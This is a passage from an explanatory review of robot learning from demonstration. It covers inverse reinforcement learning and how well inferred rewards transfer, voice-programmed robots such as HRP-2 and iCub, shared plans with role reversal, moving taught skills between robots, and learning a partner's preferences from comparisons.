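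## Does inferring the demonstrator's goal transfer better than copying actions?

Behaviour cloning teaches an agent movements, which may be wrong in a new scene even if the goal is the same. If a robot arm has learned to put a cup on a shelf and somebody raises the shelf, the arm needs different joint angles. An agent that knew the goal could work out the new movement. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it was trained on, while a reward can in principle transfer to other dynamics. Dynamics here means everything that determines what an action leads to, including where the walls are.

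Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. The agent can then use this reward to plan or to learn a policy through practice in a new situation. This helps only if the reward reflects the demonstrator's goal. A reward that misses the goal can still fit the demonstrations, just as a policy that copies actions can fit them by relying on a shortcut.

### From demonstrations to a reward

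In the method that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, the designer lists features that might matter, such as whether the cup is on the shelf and how close it is to a vase. The reward is a weighted sum w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w is the list of unknown weights. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It adds up the features over each demonstration and averages the results, which gives the demonstrator's totals μ_E.
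2. It runs an arbitrary first policy and calculates that policy's totals μ in the same way.
3. It looks for weights, with a combined length of at most 1, that put the demonstrator as far as possible ahead of every policy found so far.
4. It trains a new policy by reinforcement learning with these weights and calculates its totals.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the demonstrator's lead is smaller than a chosen number ε.

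A policy's expected reward is w · μ. If its totals μ are within ε of the demonstrator's, their expected rewards also differ by at most ε for any weights w of length 1 or less, including the true ones. (The final result may be a mixture of several policies.) The agent can therefore perform about as well as the demonstrator in the original scene without finding the true weights. This gives no assurance about a new scene, where the wrong weights may lead to different behavior than the true ones would.

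Many policies and many weights can produce the same totals. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues resolved part of this ambiguity by assuming that the demonstrator favours attempts with a higher reward but is otherwise as random as possible. This is the maximum-entropy form of inverse reinforcement learning. Leaving out discounting, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of an attempt τ as

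p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) ∏ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)),

where p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that action aₜ leads to the next state, and r is the reward. If every action has a certain outcome, the probability of an attempt from a given start is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

Suppose there are only two routes to the shelf, and the demonstrator passes close to the vase in one attempt out of ten. Let w be the reward for passing close, and let the detour have a reward of 0. At w = 0 the formula gives each route 50%. Training subtracts the formula's rate of close passes from the demonstrator's, which gives 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so w goes down. It settles at about −2.2, where the formula gives the close route 10%. The two rates now match, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, and the one careless attempt counts as noise.

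### Two rewards for one path

Ng and Russell, who formalised the problem in 2000, pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes every behaviour optimal. The maximum-entropy form rules this out if the demonstrator shows any clear preference, since a person with nothing to gain would act at random. But it leaves other ambiguities. For instance, one can add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

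to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the added terms cancel from one step to the next. If Φ is zero where the attempt ends, the total changes by −Φ(start), which is the same for every attempt, so the best behaviour doesn't change.

For example, this can cause trouble on a small grid where a robot carries a cup from square 1 to the shelf in square 3, and a wall stands between squares 4 and 5.

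| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (start) | 2 | 3 (shelf) |

The demonstrator moves right twice. Reward A gives 10 points for reaching the shelf and deducts 1 point for every move. Reward B adds the term above, with Φ set to the points the robot can still earn from each square under A. Φ is 8 in square 1, 9 in square 2, 8 in square 5 and 0 on the shelf.

| Move | Reward A | Reward B |
| --- | --- | --- |
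| Right from square 1 | −1 | −1 + 9 − 8 = 0 |
| Right from square 2 | 9 | 9 + 0 − 9 = 0 |
| Up from square 2 | −1 | −1 + 8 − 9 = −2 |

Under B, the demonstrator's moves earn 0 and any mistake earns less. The demonstrated path is therefore best under both rewards, so more recordings of it cannot show which reward is right.

Now the wall moves to between squares 2 and 3. Under A, the robot goes right, up, right and down, and earns 10 − 4 = 6 points. Under B, if the program has stored the points for each move from each square, moving right from square 2 still earns 0, even though the robot now just bumps into the wall. Every route around the wall loses at least 2 points, so the robot stays in square 2 and pushes against the wall until its time runs out.

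B fails because it includes the old position of the wall. The added term would be harmless if the program recalculated it from the square where the robot actually ends up. But a learned reward is usually a single number for each state and action, which doesn't separate the goal from Φ.

### Adversarial imitation and reusable rewards

Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a discriminator network and the agent's policy network against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator rather than the agent. The policy learns by reinforcement learning to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Unlike in behaviour cloning, the agent acts in its environment during training.

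When the agent's behaviour matches the demonstrator's, the discriminator gives every state and action the same score, 50%. A constant score is useless as a reward, so training yields only a policy, which Fu and colleagues consider less portable than a reward.

Their alternative, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, gives the discriminator a particular form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

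Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's own policy takes action a in state s. At the end of training D is again 50% everywhere, but that now means f = log π(a | s), so f still contains information about which actions the demonstrator prefers. f alone would be like Reward B in the grid, because it scores each action by how well it suited the old layout. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into g, which depends only on the current state, and h, which is meant to absorb terms of the Φ kind. After training they keep g as the reward and discard h.

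They prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, each action always has the same outcome in a given state, and the states are sufficiently linked to one another. A reward for the cup being on the shelf depends only on the state, but a reward for carrying the cup gently may also depend on the action.

In one simulated test, an agent learned a reward in a maze where it had to pass a wall on the left, then trained with that reward in a maze where it had to pass on the right. The agent reached the goal consistently only with the method whose reward depended on the state and not the action. The other methods encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

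The second test changed the agent's body. A four-legged robot called an "ant" had learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Trained on the inferred state-only reward, the ant turned to face its direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. It scored an average of 130 over five runs, well short of the 316 from training on the true reward but better than a policy copied by adversarial imitation, which scored −59 and didn't move forward. The comparison favoured the inferred reward, because the ant trained on it could practise in its damaged body while the copied policy had to work immediately.

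A reward that depends only on states can also lose information. On a simulated two-legged runner whose body and surroundings stayed the same, the version with a state-only reward scored 892, while the version whose reward could also depend on actions scored 1,840.

### When the assumed demonstrator is wrong

To infer a goal from behaviour, an algorithm needs a model of how people's goals lead to their actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse three common models. One assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that

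P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward that the demonstrator can expect after action a if every later action is the best one, and β measures how consistently they choose well. The third is the maximum-entropy model. For each, the researchers worked out which demonstrators could differ from the model and still lead it to a reward with the correct best policies, given unlimited data.

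The optimal model is not robust to any departure from its assumptions. The Boltzmann model is more robust, since it identifies the best policies correctly for any demonstrator who sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often. If the inferred reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, both the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models can be wrong only about how random the demonstrator is (β in the Boltzmann model).

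None of the three is robust in general to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person values the cup on the shelf at 10 and on a nearby table at 5, and each step of delay halves the value. If the table is one step away and the shelf three, the table is worth 2.5 and the shelf 1.25, so the person chooses the table. An algorithm that assumes no discounting infers that the table is worth at least as much as the shelf. In a new kitchen where both are one step away, the person would choose the shelf, but the agent may choose the table.

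Most models of human behaviour assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites evidence that people are often sensitive to risk and that they discount the future hyperbolically, so their preferences can change as a reward gets closer. More realistic models exist, but none is likely to capture human behaviour completely.

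Under the 2022 results, any change in the best policies counts as a failure, however small. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measured the size of the error in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, and still found that very mild mistakes in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. These results show which errors are possible, so typical errors may be smaller. An empirical study by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, also found large errors but showed that better models of the demonstrator reduced them. Knowing more about the possible rewards can also help by ruling out some wrong answers.

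Even a correct model of the demonstrator doesn't guarantee transfer. Skalse and Abate show that a reward inferred in one environment still gives the correct best policies if the starting position changes, but not necessarily if the dynamics do. A robot can therefore still rely on the inferred reward if it starts in another corner of the grid, but a moved wall or a heavier cup may expose an error that didn't show in the original scene.

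### Adding questions to demonstrations

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, observed such a failure on a real robot. They asked 15 people to teach a seven-jointed arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and keeping its hand low. The reward was a weighted sum of the hand's distance to the target, its height above the table and its distance to the block.

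Each participant taught the arm in two ways. In one, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard, and inverse reinforcement learning inferred the reward weights. The other method, DemPref, used one demonstration and 15 questions. The demonstration provided a rough estimate of the weights. For each question, the participant saw two possible movements and chose the one they preferred, and the program updated its estimate. The program selected each pair so that the answer would rule out as many weights as possible. The researchers then trained the arm in simulation with each reward and had it perform the task in a changed scene.

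Many people had trouble steering the arm. According to the Stanford AI Lab, even an experienced robot user produced choppy movements and didn't quite get the hand to the target. The rewards inferred from five such demonstrations often failed badly. In many cases the arm didn't even try to reach the target because the algorithm had given too much weight to avoiding the block, which mattered in a test scene where the block stood closer to the robot.

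The inferred weights could produce the right movement in the original scene and still be wrong. Suppose that moving to the target brings the hand 50 centimetres closer to it but also 20 centimetres closer to the block. If the inferred weights are both 1, the movement scores 50 − 20 = 30 points and the arm moves. If the true weight for the block is 0.5, the movement scores 50 − 10 = 40 points and the arm still moves. In a new scene where the same movement brings the hand 60 centimetres closer to the block, the true weights give 50 − 30 = 20 points, but the inferred weights give 50 − 60 = −10, so the arm stays where it is when it should move.

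Participants thought the DemPref arm did the task better and preferred to use that system again. Each difference would have had about a 2% chance of arising if people had no preference. Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained about the roughly 45-second wait for each question.

In simulation, Palan and colleagues could compare the inferred weights with the true ones. They counted how many questions a system without demonstrations needed to match the accuracy DemPref reached after one demonstration and ten questions.

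| Simulated task | Questions with one demonstration | Questions without demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving on a motorway | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with the arm | 10 | 20 |

More demonstrations didn't always help. For the arm, starting with three was worse than starting with one, probably because the demonstrations were poor and made the program confident in the wrong weights. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a later work on the method, argues that it is most efficient to collect demonstrations first and ask questions afterwards.

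The study with real people is fairly weak evidence about transfer. It measured participants' opinions instead of how often the arm reached the target. It also didn't include behaviour cloning, so it cannot show whether copying would have done better or worse. It does show that an inferred goal can fail after a small change to the scene. Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training scenes would help inverse reinforcement learning.

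### Demonstrations from several environments

In the grid, one extra recording with the wall between squares 2 and 3 would rule out Reward B. The demonstrator would walk round the wall, whereas under Reward B the best choice is to push against it. Villin and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can remove this kind of ambiguity.

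The researchers tested the idea in small artificial worlds with 20 states and five actions. Each run used ten training environments with the same reward but different dynamics, and each method received 100 demonstrations. The researchers measured performance in 1,000 environments the learner had never seen. The table gives the largest shortfall from the best possible result, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs, so lower is better. The training environments in the "evenly different" sets all differed from one another to a similar degree, while some of those in the "unevenly different" sets were much more alike than others.

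| Method | Training environments used | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Adversarial imitation, discriminator reused as reward | One | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| Robust imitation of actions | Several | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, each environment in turn | All ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
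| Inverse reinforcement learning, most informative environment each time | Chosen from ten | 2.9 | 12.6 |

With demonstrations from one environment, inferring the goal transferred slightly worse than copying, even though it had an advantage. The program used the inferred reward to compute a new policy for every test environment, while the cloned policy had to work unchanged. The discriminator from adversarial imitation did worst, as one would expect from Fu and colleagues' explanation.

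When the environments differed evenly, most of the improvement came from their variety. Robust imitation, which learns a single policy from experts in varied environments, reduced the shortfall from 15.1 to 4.9 without inferring a goal. Inferring the reward from all ten reduced it only a little further. When the environments differed unevenly, however, robust imitation did worse than ordinary cloning, and inferring the reward and choosing where to ask for the next demonstration worked best.

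To make that choice, the algorithm tracks which parts of the reward are still uncertain and picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would reveal most about them. In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, this method did as well with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These were informative because the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same.

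Villin and colleagues also prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. One roughly halves each time the number of demonstrations doubles. The other comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any training environment, so more demonstrations in the training environments cannot reduce it. For example, if the shelf is empty in every training kitchen, no number of demonstrations there can show how much the owner minds a broken wine glass.

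The case for inferring goals is therefore strongest when the goal is a state of the world and people can demonstrate it in conditions that distinguish it from other explanations of their actions. The robot must also be able to plan or practise in the new scene. If all the demonstrations come from one kitchen, current evidence gives little reason to expect an inferred reward to transfer better than a cloned policy.

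A real kitchen would also be much harder than these tests. Villin and colleagues used a simulated expert, supplied the algorithm with the expert's degree of randomness, and gave each state and action its own feature. Their program could calculate the best policy exactly. A robot that learns from camera images has to work out which features are relevant. If it wrongly infers that the goal is to have a red object on the shelf, it may plan a new movement to put a red bowl there.

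## How is a robot programmed by working with a person, and what carries over?

A robot that has inferred a goal still has to work out how to reach it. In programming by cooperation, a person can tell the robot how by naming the steps while they work on the task together. The robot then stores these named steps instead of a path for its joints. This helps the skill transfer, because "grasp the cup" is still the right step after somebody moves the cup, even though the joint angles for grasping it have changed.

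Boucher and Dominey concluded from their two experiments that the approach is robust for learning sequences of varying complexity. A robot could learn a sequence reliably and still be unable to use it in another room, so transfer needs separate evidence, most of which comes from Dominey's later work.

### Spoken commands as a programming language

In a 2007 book chapter, Dominey describes a system for programming a robot by voice. The robot starts with a set of primitives, which are ready-made basic actions such as "open left hand", and each one has its own spoken command. Teaching then works as follows:

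1. The person says "learn", and the system starts recording.
2. The person directs the robot through the task, one command at a time.
3. The system stores the commands in the order in which the person gave them.
4. Later, the person says "macro", and the robot repeats the stored sequence.

For the cup, the commands might be "open hand", "reach for the cup", "close hand", "reach for the shelf" and "open hand". The next time, one word replaces all five. A single pass is enough because the system only has to store the five commands, whereas behaviour cloning has to estimate a rule that fits thousands of pairs of observations and actions.

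A plain sequence runs the same way every time, so the system has three more words that make it depend on the situation. "Wait" pauses the sequence until something happens, and "if" and "otherwise" choose between two ways of continuing. For example, a person could tell the robot to put the cup in the sink if the cup is dirty and otherwise on the shelf.

The robot handles only the conditions that the user has named. If nobody mentions the wine glass on the shelf, the robot follows the same steps whether or not the glass is there. The number of cases also grows quickly, since three yes-or-no conditions allow eight combinations, and the user has to think of every one that needs different treatment. However, the user can read or hear the stored steps and notice that none of them deals with wine glasses. Such a gap is much harder to find in a neural network with 80 million adjustable numbers.

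### Building a table with HRP-2

Dominey reports a test of the system on HRP-2, a Japanese humanoid robot, which helped a person assemble a table. For the first two legs, the person gave every command separately. The person then programmed the sequence and used it for the other two legs.

| Leg | How the person directed the robot | Time (minutes:seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ten separate commands | 3:25 |
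| 2 | Ten separate commands | 3:24 |
| 3 | Stored sequence | 2:11 |
| 4 | Stored sequence | 2:33 |

The average time fell by about a minute, or 31%. Practice is an unlikely explanation, because the users already knew the system and the second leg took almost exactly as long as the first. But their experience also limits the result, since a new user may need much longer to program a working sequence. There were also only four legs, and the two with the stored sequence differed by 22 seconds.

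All four legs required the same job, so the saving shows that the robot could repeat a sequence and that the person had less to say. Taking the table apart was a more relevant test of transfer. The robot could reuse its primitives, the ready-made actions, but the person had to supply the order of the steps again. By the standard set out at the start, where an experimenter counts or withholds the person's help, the generalisation was partly the robot's and partly the user's.

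The person can also give the wrong command. In another test in the chapter, a user who was giving the robot a plan for a maze confused left and right. A system that stores commands as it receives them will also store the mistake and repeat it whenever the plan runs. A user who directs the robot live can see it turn the wrong way and correct it, as with the interventions described earlier, but one who dictates the whole plan beforehand discovers the mistake only when the robot tries it.

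The most serious limit was that the primitives' joint angles were fixed in the program, and the experimenters had also set the relevant positions in advance. "Take the leg" therefore meant "move the hand to this spot and close it". If the leg lay 10 centimetres further along, the hand would miss it, even though the person had named the right object. The robot behaved as if it had learned the rule "go left" from the cup example, except that a programmer had written the rule.

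### Commands with blanks in them

In *Real-Time Spoken-Language Programming for Cooperative Interaction with a Humanoid Apprentice*, Dominey, Mallet and Yoshida (2009) added vision and motion planning to the HRP-2 system to make stored sequences less sensitive to where things are at the start. In general, vision can find an object's current position and a motion planner can compute a path to it, so neither the position nor the path has to be programmed beforehand.

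They also let the user teach commands with an argument, a blank that the user fills in each time. "Give me X" is one such command. In the notation of a programming language, the stored sequence might be

give(X) = [locate X, reach for X, close hand, move hand to person, open hand].

The user teaches a function once, and it then applies to a table leg, a screwdriver or a cup. The system can hold several functions. With four functions and ten objects, a person teaches four sequences and can ask for 40 different tasks.

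Vision-language-action models have to learn this separation of action and object from data, and the smaller model in Emukpere and colleagues' tests failed to. A function with a blank handles new combinations of object and place by design, if the vision system finds the object and the hand can hold it. The difficulty now lies in meeting those two conditions. For example, "Give me X" is still the correct function for a wet bar of soap, but the primitive for closing the hand may not grip it properly.

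### Anticipating the next command

Speaking every command and checking that the robot has understood take time. *Towards a Platform-Independent Cooperative Human Robot Interaction System* (Lallée, Pattacini and colleagues, 2012) includes a dialogue in which a person teaches a robot the name and type of one coffee cup, and the robot stops twice to ask whether it heard correctly.

Dominey, Metta and colleagues (2008), in *Anticipation and initiative in human-humanoid interaction*, tried to make such exchanges faster by using the repetition in a task. The system that Dominey and colleagues describe keeps an interaction history, a literal record of everything that person and robot have done together. While they work, it keeps searching the record for sequences that begin like the current one. If the latest actions are c₁, …, cₘ, and the record contains the same m actions followed by some action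 h, the system predicts that h comes next. What the robot does with the prediction depends on how often the person has confirmed earlier ones:

- At level 1, it predicts what the person will say, and skips the question "did you say ...?" if the prediction is right.
- At level 2, it proposes the next action.
- At level 3, it carries out the next action on its own initiative.

With a four-legged table, the robot could start predicting during the second leg. No one has to say "learn", because the system records everything and finds the repeated steps itself.

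Dominey and colleagues tested this in a cooperative assembly task and report that the successive levels made the work faster and more fluid. Others have found benefits from similar behaviour. In one study that Hoffman describes in *Anticipation in Human-Robot Interaction*, anticipation made the team more efficient and made the robot seem more committed to the team. In *Robot initiative in a team learning task increases the rhythm of interaction*, Ivaldi, Anzalone and colleagues (2014) had people teach a humanoid about the properties of objects. When the robot took the initiative, the pace went up, but perceived engagement didn't. A faster pace can also be a drawback, as it probably was for the classroom robot's teacher.

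Anticipation depends on the new task being like the old one. Suppose the record contains "take the cup" followed by "put it on the shelf" twenty times. Today the cup is dirty and belongs in the sink. Both tasks begin with the same command, so a system that matches only the commands will predict the shelf. At level 2 the person can say no, but at level 3 the robot is already moving the cup to the shelf. The prediction relies on previous actions, the same kind of cue that misled Lee's drone, although the assembly robot needs a person's confirmation to reach a higher level.

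### Shared plans and role reversal

The sequences so far contain only the robot's actions, while a shared plan also includes the person's and assigns each action of a joint task to one of the two. Lallée and colleagues took the idea from research on small children. At 14 to 24 months, children can watch two adults do a cooperative task once or twice and then take the part of either adult. This suggests that they understand the task as a coordinated series of actions by two people and haven't just memorised movements. Lallée and colleagues call this understanding a "bird's eye view".

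The robot's example task is a game in which one partner lifts a box and the other moves the toy underneath it. The person dictates the plan, and after each step the robot asks what comes next. The steps use the names Robert and Larry as placeholders for the two players. When the plan runs, the robot asks who will start and fills in the actual names.

| Step in the stored plan | If the robot starts | If the person starts |
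| --- | --- | --- |
| Robert grasps the box | Robot lifts the box | Person lifts the box |
| Larry puts the toy on the left | Person moves the toy | Robot moves the toy |
| Robert releases the box in the middle | Robot puts the box down | Person puts the box down |

Swapping the two columns is called role reversal. The robot needs no further teaching to do this, because the plan already contains both roles. A robot that had copied only the first player's movements could lift a box, but would have no plan for what to do when the person lifted it first.

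Role reversal works only if the robot can perform both parts. If Larry's job were to screw in a table leg, the plan could be reversed, but a robot that cannot handle a screwdriver could not carry it out. The plan also contains nothing about Larry's habits, such as how fast he works or which side he reaches from, so any new person can take his place in it. However, the robot needs more than the plan to work well with a new partner.

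The toy game also shows how taught actions build on one another. The robot started without a "put" action, so when a person told it to put the toy on the left, it replied that it didn't know the word and asked for an explanation. The person said "grasp the toy" and then "release toy on left", and declared the explanation finished. From then on, "put" was a command with blanks for the object and the place, and the robot used it with other objects and in other places. The second step of the shared plan uses "put" like a built-in action.

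### Learning a plan by watching

A robot can also learn a shared plan by watching two people, but it must then recognise their actions. The system of Lallée and colleagues looks for three kinds of event: something moves or stops, two things come into contact or separate, and something appears or disappears. When Larry takes a ball, his hand starts to move, the hand touches the ball, both move together, and both stop. The program treats events less than a second apart as parts of one action and compares the series with those in its database. If it finds no match, it asks the person to name the action and say who did what to which object.

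The description leaves out who acts and what they act on, so a robot that has learned "Larry takes the ball" can also recognise Robert taking a coffee cup. In an earlier test with over 100 presentations of five actions (cover, uncover, put, take and touch), the system needed on average fewer than three examples of each action before it recognised it without error.

The system can learn from so few examples because its designers, like Calinon and Billard, decided in advance what matters, in this case movement, contact and visibility. It therefore cannot distinguish actions that differ only in other ways, such as placing a cup gently and slamming it down, which involve the same contacts in the same order.

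The program also treats two actions as one when they come too close together, such as when a person takes a cup and puts it somewhere else less than a second later. Lallée and colleagues therefore had their demonstrators show one action, wait for the robot's response, and then show the next, which people don't do when they work together at an ordinary pace.

### Moving what was taught to another robot

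Lallée and colleagues then tested whether one robot could use what another had learned. They used two iCubs, one in Lyon and one in Genoa, and a third robot, BERT2, in Bristol. The iCub is a humanoid with 53 joints, about the size of a small child. BERT2 was a humanoid torso with two arms, still under construction at the time.

The Lyon iCub used its own cameras and a program that recognised objects by their appearance, while BERT2 used eight infrared cameras around the room to track reflective markers on the objects and on the person's clothing. Both systems wrote each object's position, orientation and visibility into a store with the same format. The rest of the architecture read from this store, so the action recogniser worked the same way whether a position came from a marker or a camera image.

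Movement worked in a similar way. The designers gave the robots five atomic actions: grasp, release, point, reach and orient. A plan contained only the names of an action and an object. A program looked up where the object was, and a controller specific to each robot computed how to move the arm there. The laboratories exchanged the taught actions and plans as text files over the internet.

| What the robots exchanged | Taught on | Used on | Result |
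| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How to recognise "put" and "take" | BERT2 | iCub in Lyon | 17 of 20 correct (85%) |
| How to perform "put" | iCub in Lyon | iCub in Genoa | Worked |
| The plan with the box and the toy | iCub in Lyon | iCub in Genoa | Worked, with a person as partner |

Only the first row has a success rate. It comes from 20 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%, but even the low end is above the 50% expected from guessing between two actions. Lallée and colleagues attribute the three errors to noise in the Lyon robot's vision, which sometimes registered movement where there was none. If so, the knowledge transferred despite the errors. Teaching the Lyon robot the same two actions and repeating the 20 trials would have tested this directly.

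At 85% accuracy per action, a robot that learned the three-step toy game by watching would get all three steps right only about 61% of the time, assuming its errors were independent. Dictating the plan avoids this problem but requires someone who can put the task into words.

The other two rows demonstrate that the transfer is possible, but between two robots of the same design, which is an easy test of moving a skill to another body. Lallée and colleagues count the two iCubs as different platforms because their arms work differently. The Genoa robot could measure forces on its limbs, while the Lyon robot controlled only position. No plan or action moved from an iCub to BERT2's arms.

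### Why the plan travels further than the movement

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's condition for a correspondence helps explain why the plans could transfer between robots. Suppose "grasp" and "release" meet this condition on two robots, so that each action leads to matching results from matching starting points. After both robots grasp the toy, they are in matching states, so "release" also leads to matching results. The same holds for any longer sequence of the two actions. Engineers then have to solve the correspondence problem only for the five atomic actions, and every plan made from them will transfer too. With behaviour cloning, they would have to solve it for the whole stream of joint positions.

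Lallée and colleagues make the same distinction. They write that knowing how to grasp or walk is specific to a particular body and cannot transfer to a different one, but a plan such as walking to a table and grasping a bottle can.

The argument assumes that the primitives work, and getting them to work can take a lot of effort on each robot. In Genoa, the vision system often misjudged where an object was, which could make a grasp fail. The researchers had the hand move towards the object and stop as soon as the force sensors registered contact, which made successful grasps significantly more likely. An operator could also guide the robot's hand to the right place for grasping a certain object, and the robot stored the correction. So although the Genoa robot received its plans ready-made, it learned part of its grasping from hand guidance, the most traditional form of learning from demonstration.

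Small differences in how reliably the primitives work also compound over a plan. Putting away five cups takes at least ten primitives, a grasp and a release for each cup. If each of the ten succeeds 95% of the time, the robot completes the plan without a failure in about 60% of attempts. A second robot running the same plan with primitives that succeed 80% of the time does so in only 11%. Errors compound in much the same way in a cloned policy, but here each primitive starts by looking up where things are now, so a cup that ends up 2 centimetres off doesn't throw off every later movement.

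Failures can also be easier to deal with than those of a cloned policy. If the Lyon robot has no position for the toy, it says that it can't grasp the toy because it doesn't know where the toy is. If someone tells it to release something when its hands are empty, it says that they are empty. The person can then move the toy into view or give a different command. A cloned policy in the same situation would probably produce some movement anyway. However, the robot can only report failures that its designers foresaw, which may not include a cup slipping out of its fingers halfway to the shelf.

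### What still has to be supplied in a new place

Several abilities that look learned in these experiments were built in. People taught the robots names for objects, but the robots could already recognise those objects because the researchers had prepared visual templates for the iCub and marker patterns for BERT2. The robot would need a new template to recognise a new cup before anyone could teach it the cup's name.

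Once the robot can recognise an object, a person can tell it the object's name and type so that it can apply general knowledge to the object. The system came with a network of over 400 concepts about everyday things. After learning that the coffee cup is a cup, the robot could point to it when someone asked for "a cup" and apply whatever else the network contained about cups. This kind of generalisation takes only a few words, but it doesn't help the robot hold the cup.

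To turn a camera image into a position, the Lyon robot assumed that everything lay on a flat table, so it would compute the wrong position for a cup on a shelf. The system also used predefined places for "left" and "middle", with "left" being a marker on the table. The robots could cope with changes of position and object, but only on the table and among the objects that the designers had prepared.

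When robots share knowledge, they may have been taught different things under the same name. "Put away" may mean putting something in the dishwasher in one household and on the shelf in another. Lallée and colleagues left the user to resolve such conflicts between files, and they expected untrained users to find the whole procedure difficult.

They also describe the robots' speech as "relatively primitive and sometimes ungrammatical". This is now the most outdated of the limits, since current language models can interpret requests in ordinary wording and split a task into subtasks, as the one in CRAFT did. A person could then say "clear the table" without spelling out every grasp and release. But the robot must still be able to carry out each step. If it has no reliable action for wiping a surface, understanding the word "wipe" better won't enable it to do so.

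*The Coordinating Role of Language in Real-Time Multi-Modal Learning of Cooperative Tasks* (Petit and colleagues, 2013) describes a more direct way to handle missing actions. In this system, a person and a robot agree on a shared plan by talking, and can renegotiate it while they carry it out. If the plan needs an action the robot doesn't have, the person can teach it on the spot by demonstrating it or by moving the robot's arm. A small humanoid called Nao learned a cooperative task this way, and the researchers then set up the same learning ability on an iCub.

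The transfer between Nao and the iCub goes further than the exchange between Lyon and Genoa in one respect, because the two robots have different bodies. However, Petit and colleagues present it as transferring the ability to learn, which is easier than transferring a finished skill. An action taught by guiding Nao's arm is a recording of Nao's joints, so a robot with longer arms and different hands would need a translation of that recording or a new lesson.

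## How does an agent learn a partner's wishes, and does this hold with other partners?

A robot that knows every step of a shared plan may still not know how its partner wants the job done. One person may want a cup put on the shelf as fast as possible, while another would rather wait than have the robot's arm pass close to a vase. The robot can infer such wishes from what the person chooses, does or corrects. But every such inference relies on assumptions about how people behave, which may not hold for a different partner.

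### Learning from comparisons

In APRIL, the method motivated by robot swarms, an expert only had to judge which of two attempts was better, but the researchers left open what happens when the expert misjudges. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) addresses that problem. It keeps APRIL's cycle, in which the robot shows a new behaviour and the person chooses between it and the best one so far. In another version, the person sees two new behaviours in each round, but the researchers tested the first version because it is less work for the person.

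After each pick, the program updates its estimate of the person's utility, a number for how much the person values a behaviour. The utility is again a weighted sum of the behaviour's features, U(y) = ⟨w, y⟩. The program keeps a probability for every possible set of weights w rather than choosing a single set.

To learn from fallible answers, the program needs a rule for how often people make mistakes. A common choice is the logistic formula,

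P(the person prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(y) − U(y′)))).

This is the Boltzmann rule from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to two options with β = 1. If both behaviours have the same utility, the person picks each one 50% of the time. With a utility difference of 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time, and with a difference of 3, 95% of the time. The person therefore makes fewer mistakes as the difference in utility grows.

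Suppose the arm shows a fast route close to the vase and a slow route well away from it. The program initially assigns equal probability to the person being hurried or cautious. The fast route is worth 1 point more to a hurried person, and the slow route is worth 2 points more to a cautious person. The person picks the slow route. A hurried person would do this 27% of the time and a cautious one 88% of the time, so the probability that the person is cautious rises from 50% to 77%. A second choice of the slow route raises it to 91%.

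Akrour and colleagues used a simpler rule, in which the person never errs if the utility difference is larger than a limit δ. Below that limit, the probability of picking y is (δ + z) / 2δ, where z is the utility of y minus that of y′. With δ = 2 and z = 1, this gives 75%, close to the logistic formula. Because δ is unknown, the program averages over all values from 0 to a maximum M. It also lets δ differ from one answer to the next, because with a fixed δ a single large mistake could hide an otherwise consistent set of wishes.

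The program chooses which behaviour to show next by estimating how much the person's pick will be worth. Suppose the best behaviour so far is worth 5 points. If the robot shows a near-copy, the pick will also be worth 5. A new route that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 8 averages only 4.5, but the person will keep the old behaviour if the new one is worse. The pick will therefore be worth 5 or 8, an average of 6.5, so the program shows the new route.

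| Task | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- |
| Finding the best squares in a grid of 25 | 30 |
| Small humanoid robot reaching a target posture, 13 possible states | 10 |
| The same robot, 20 possible states | 24 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart (simulated) | 2 |
| Keeping a bicycle upright (simulated) | 15 |

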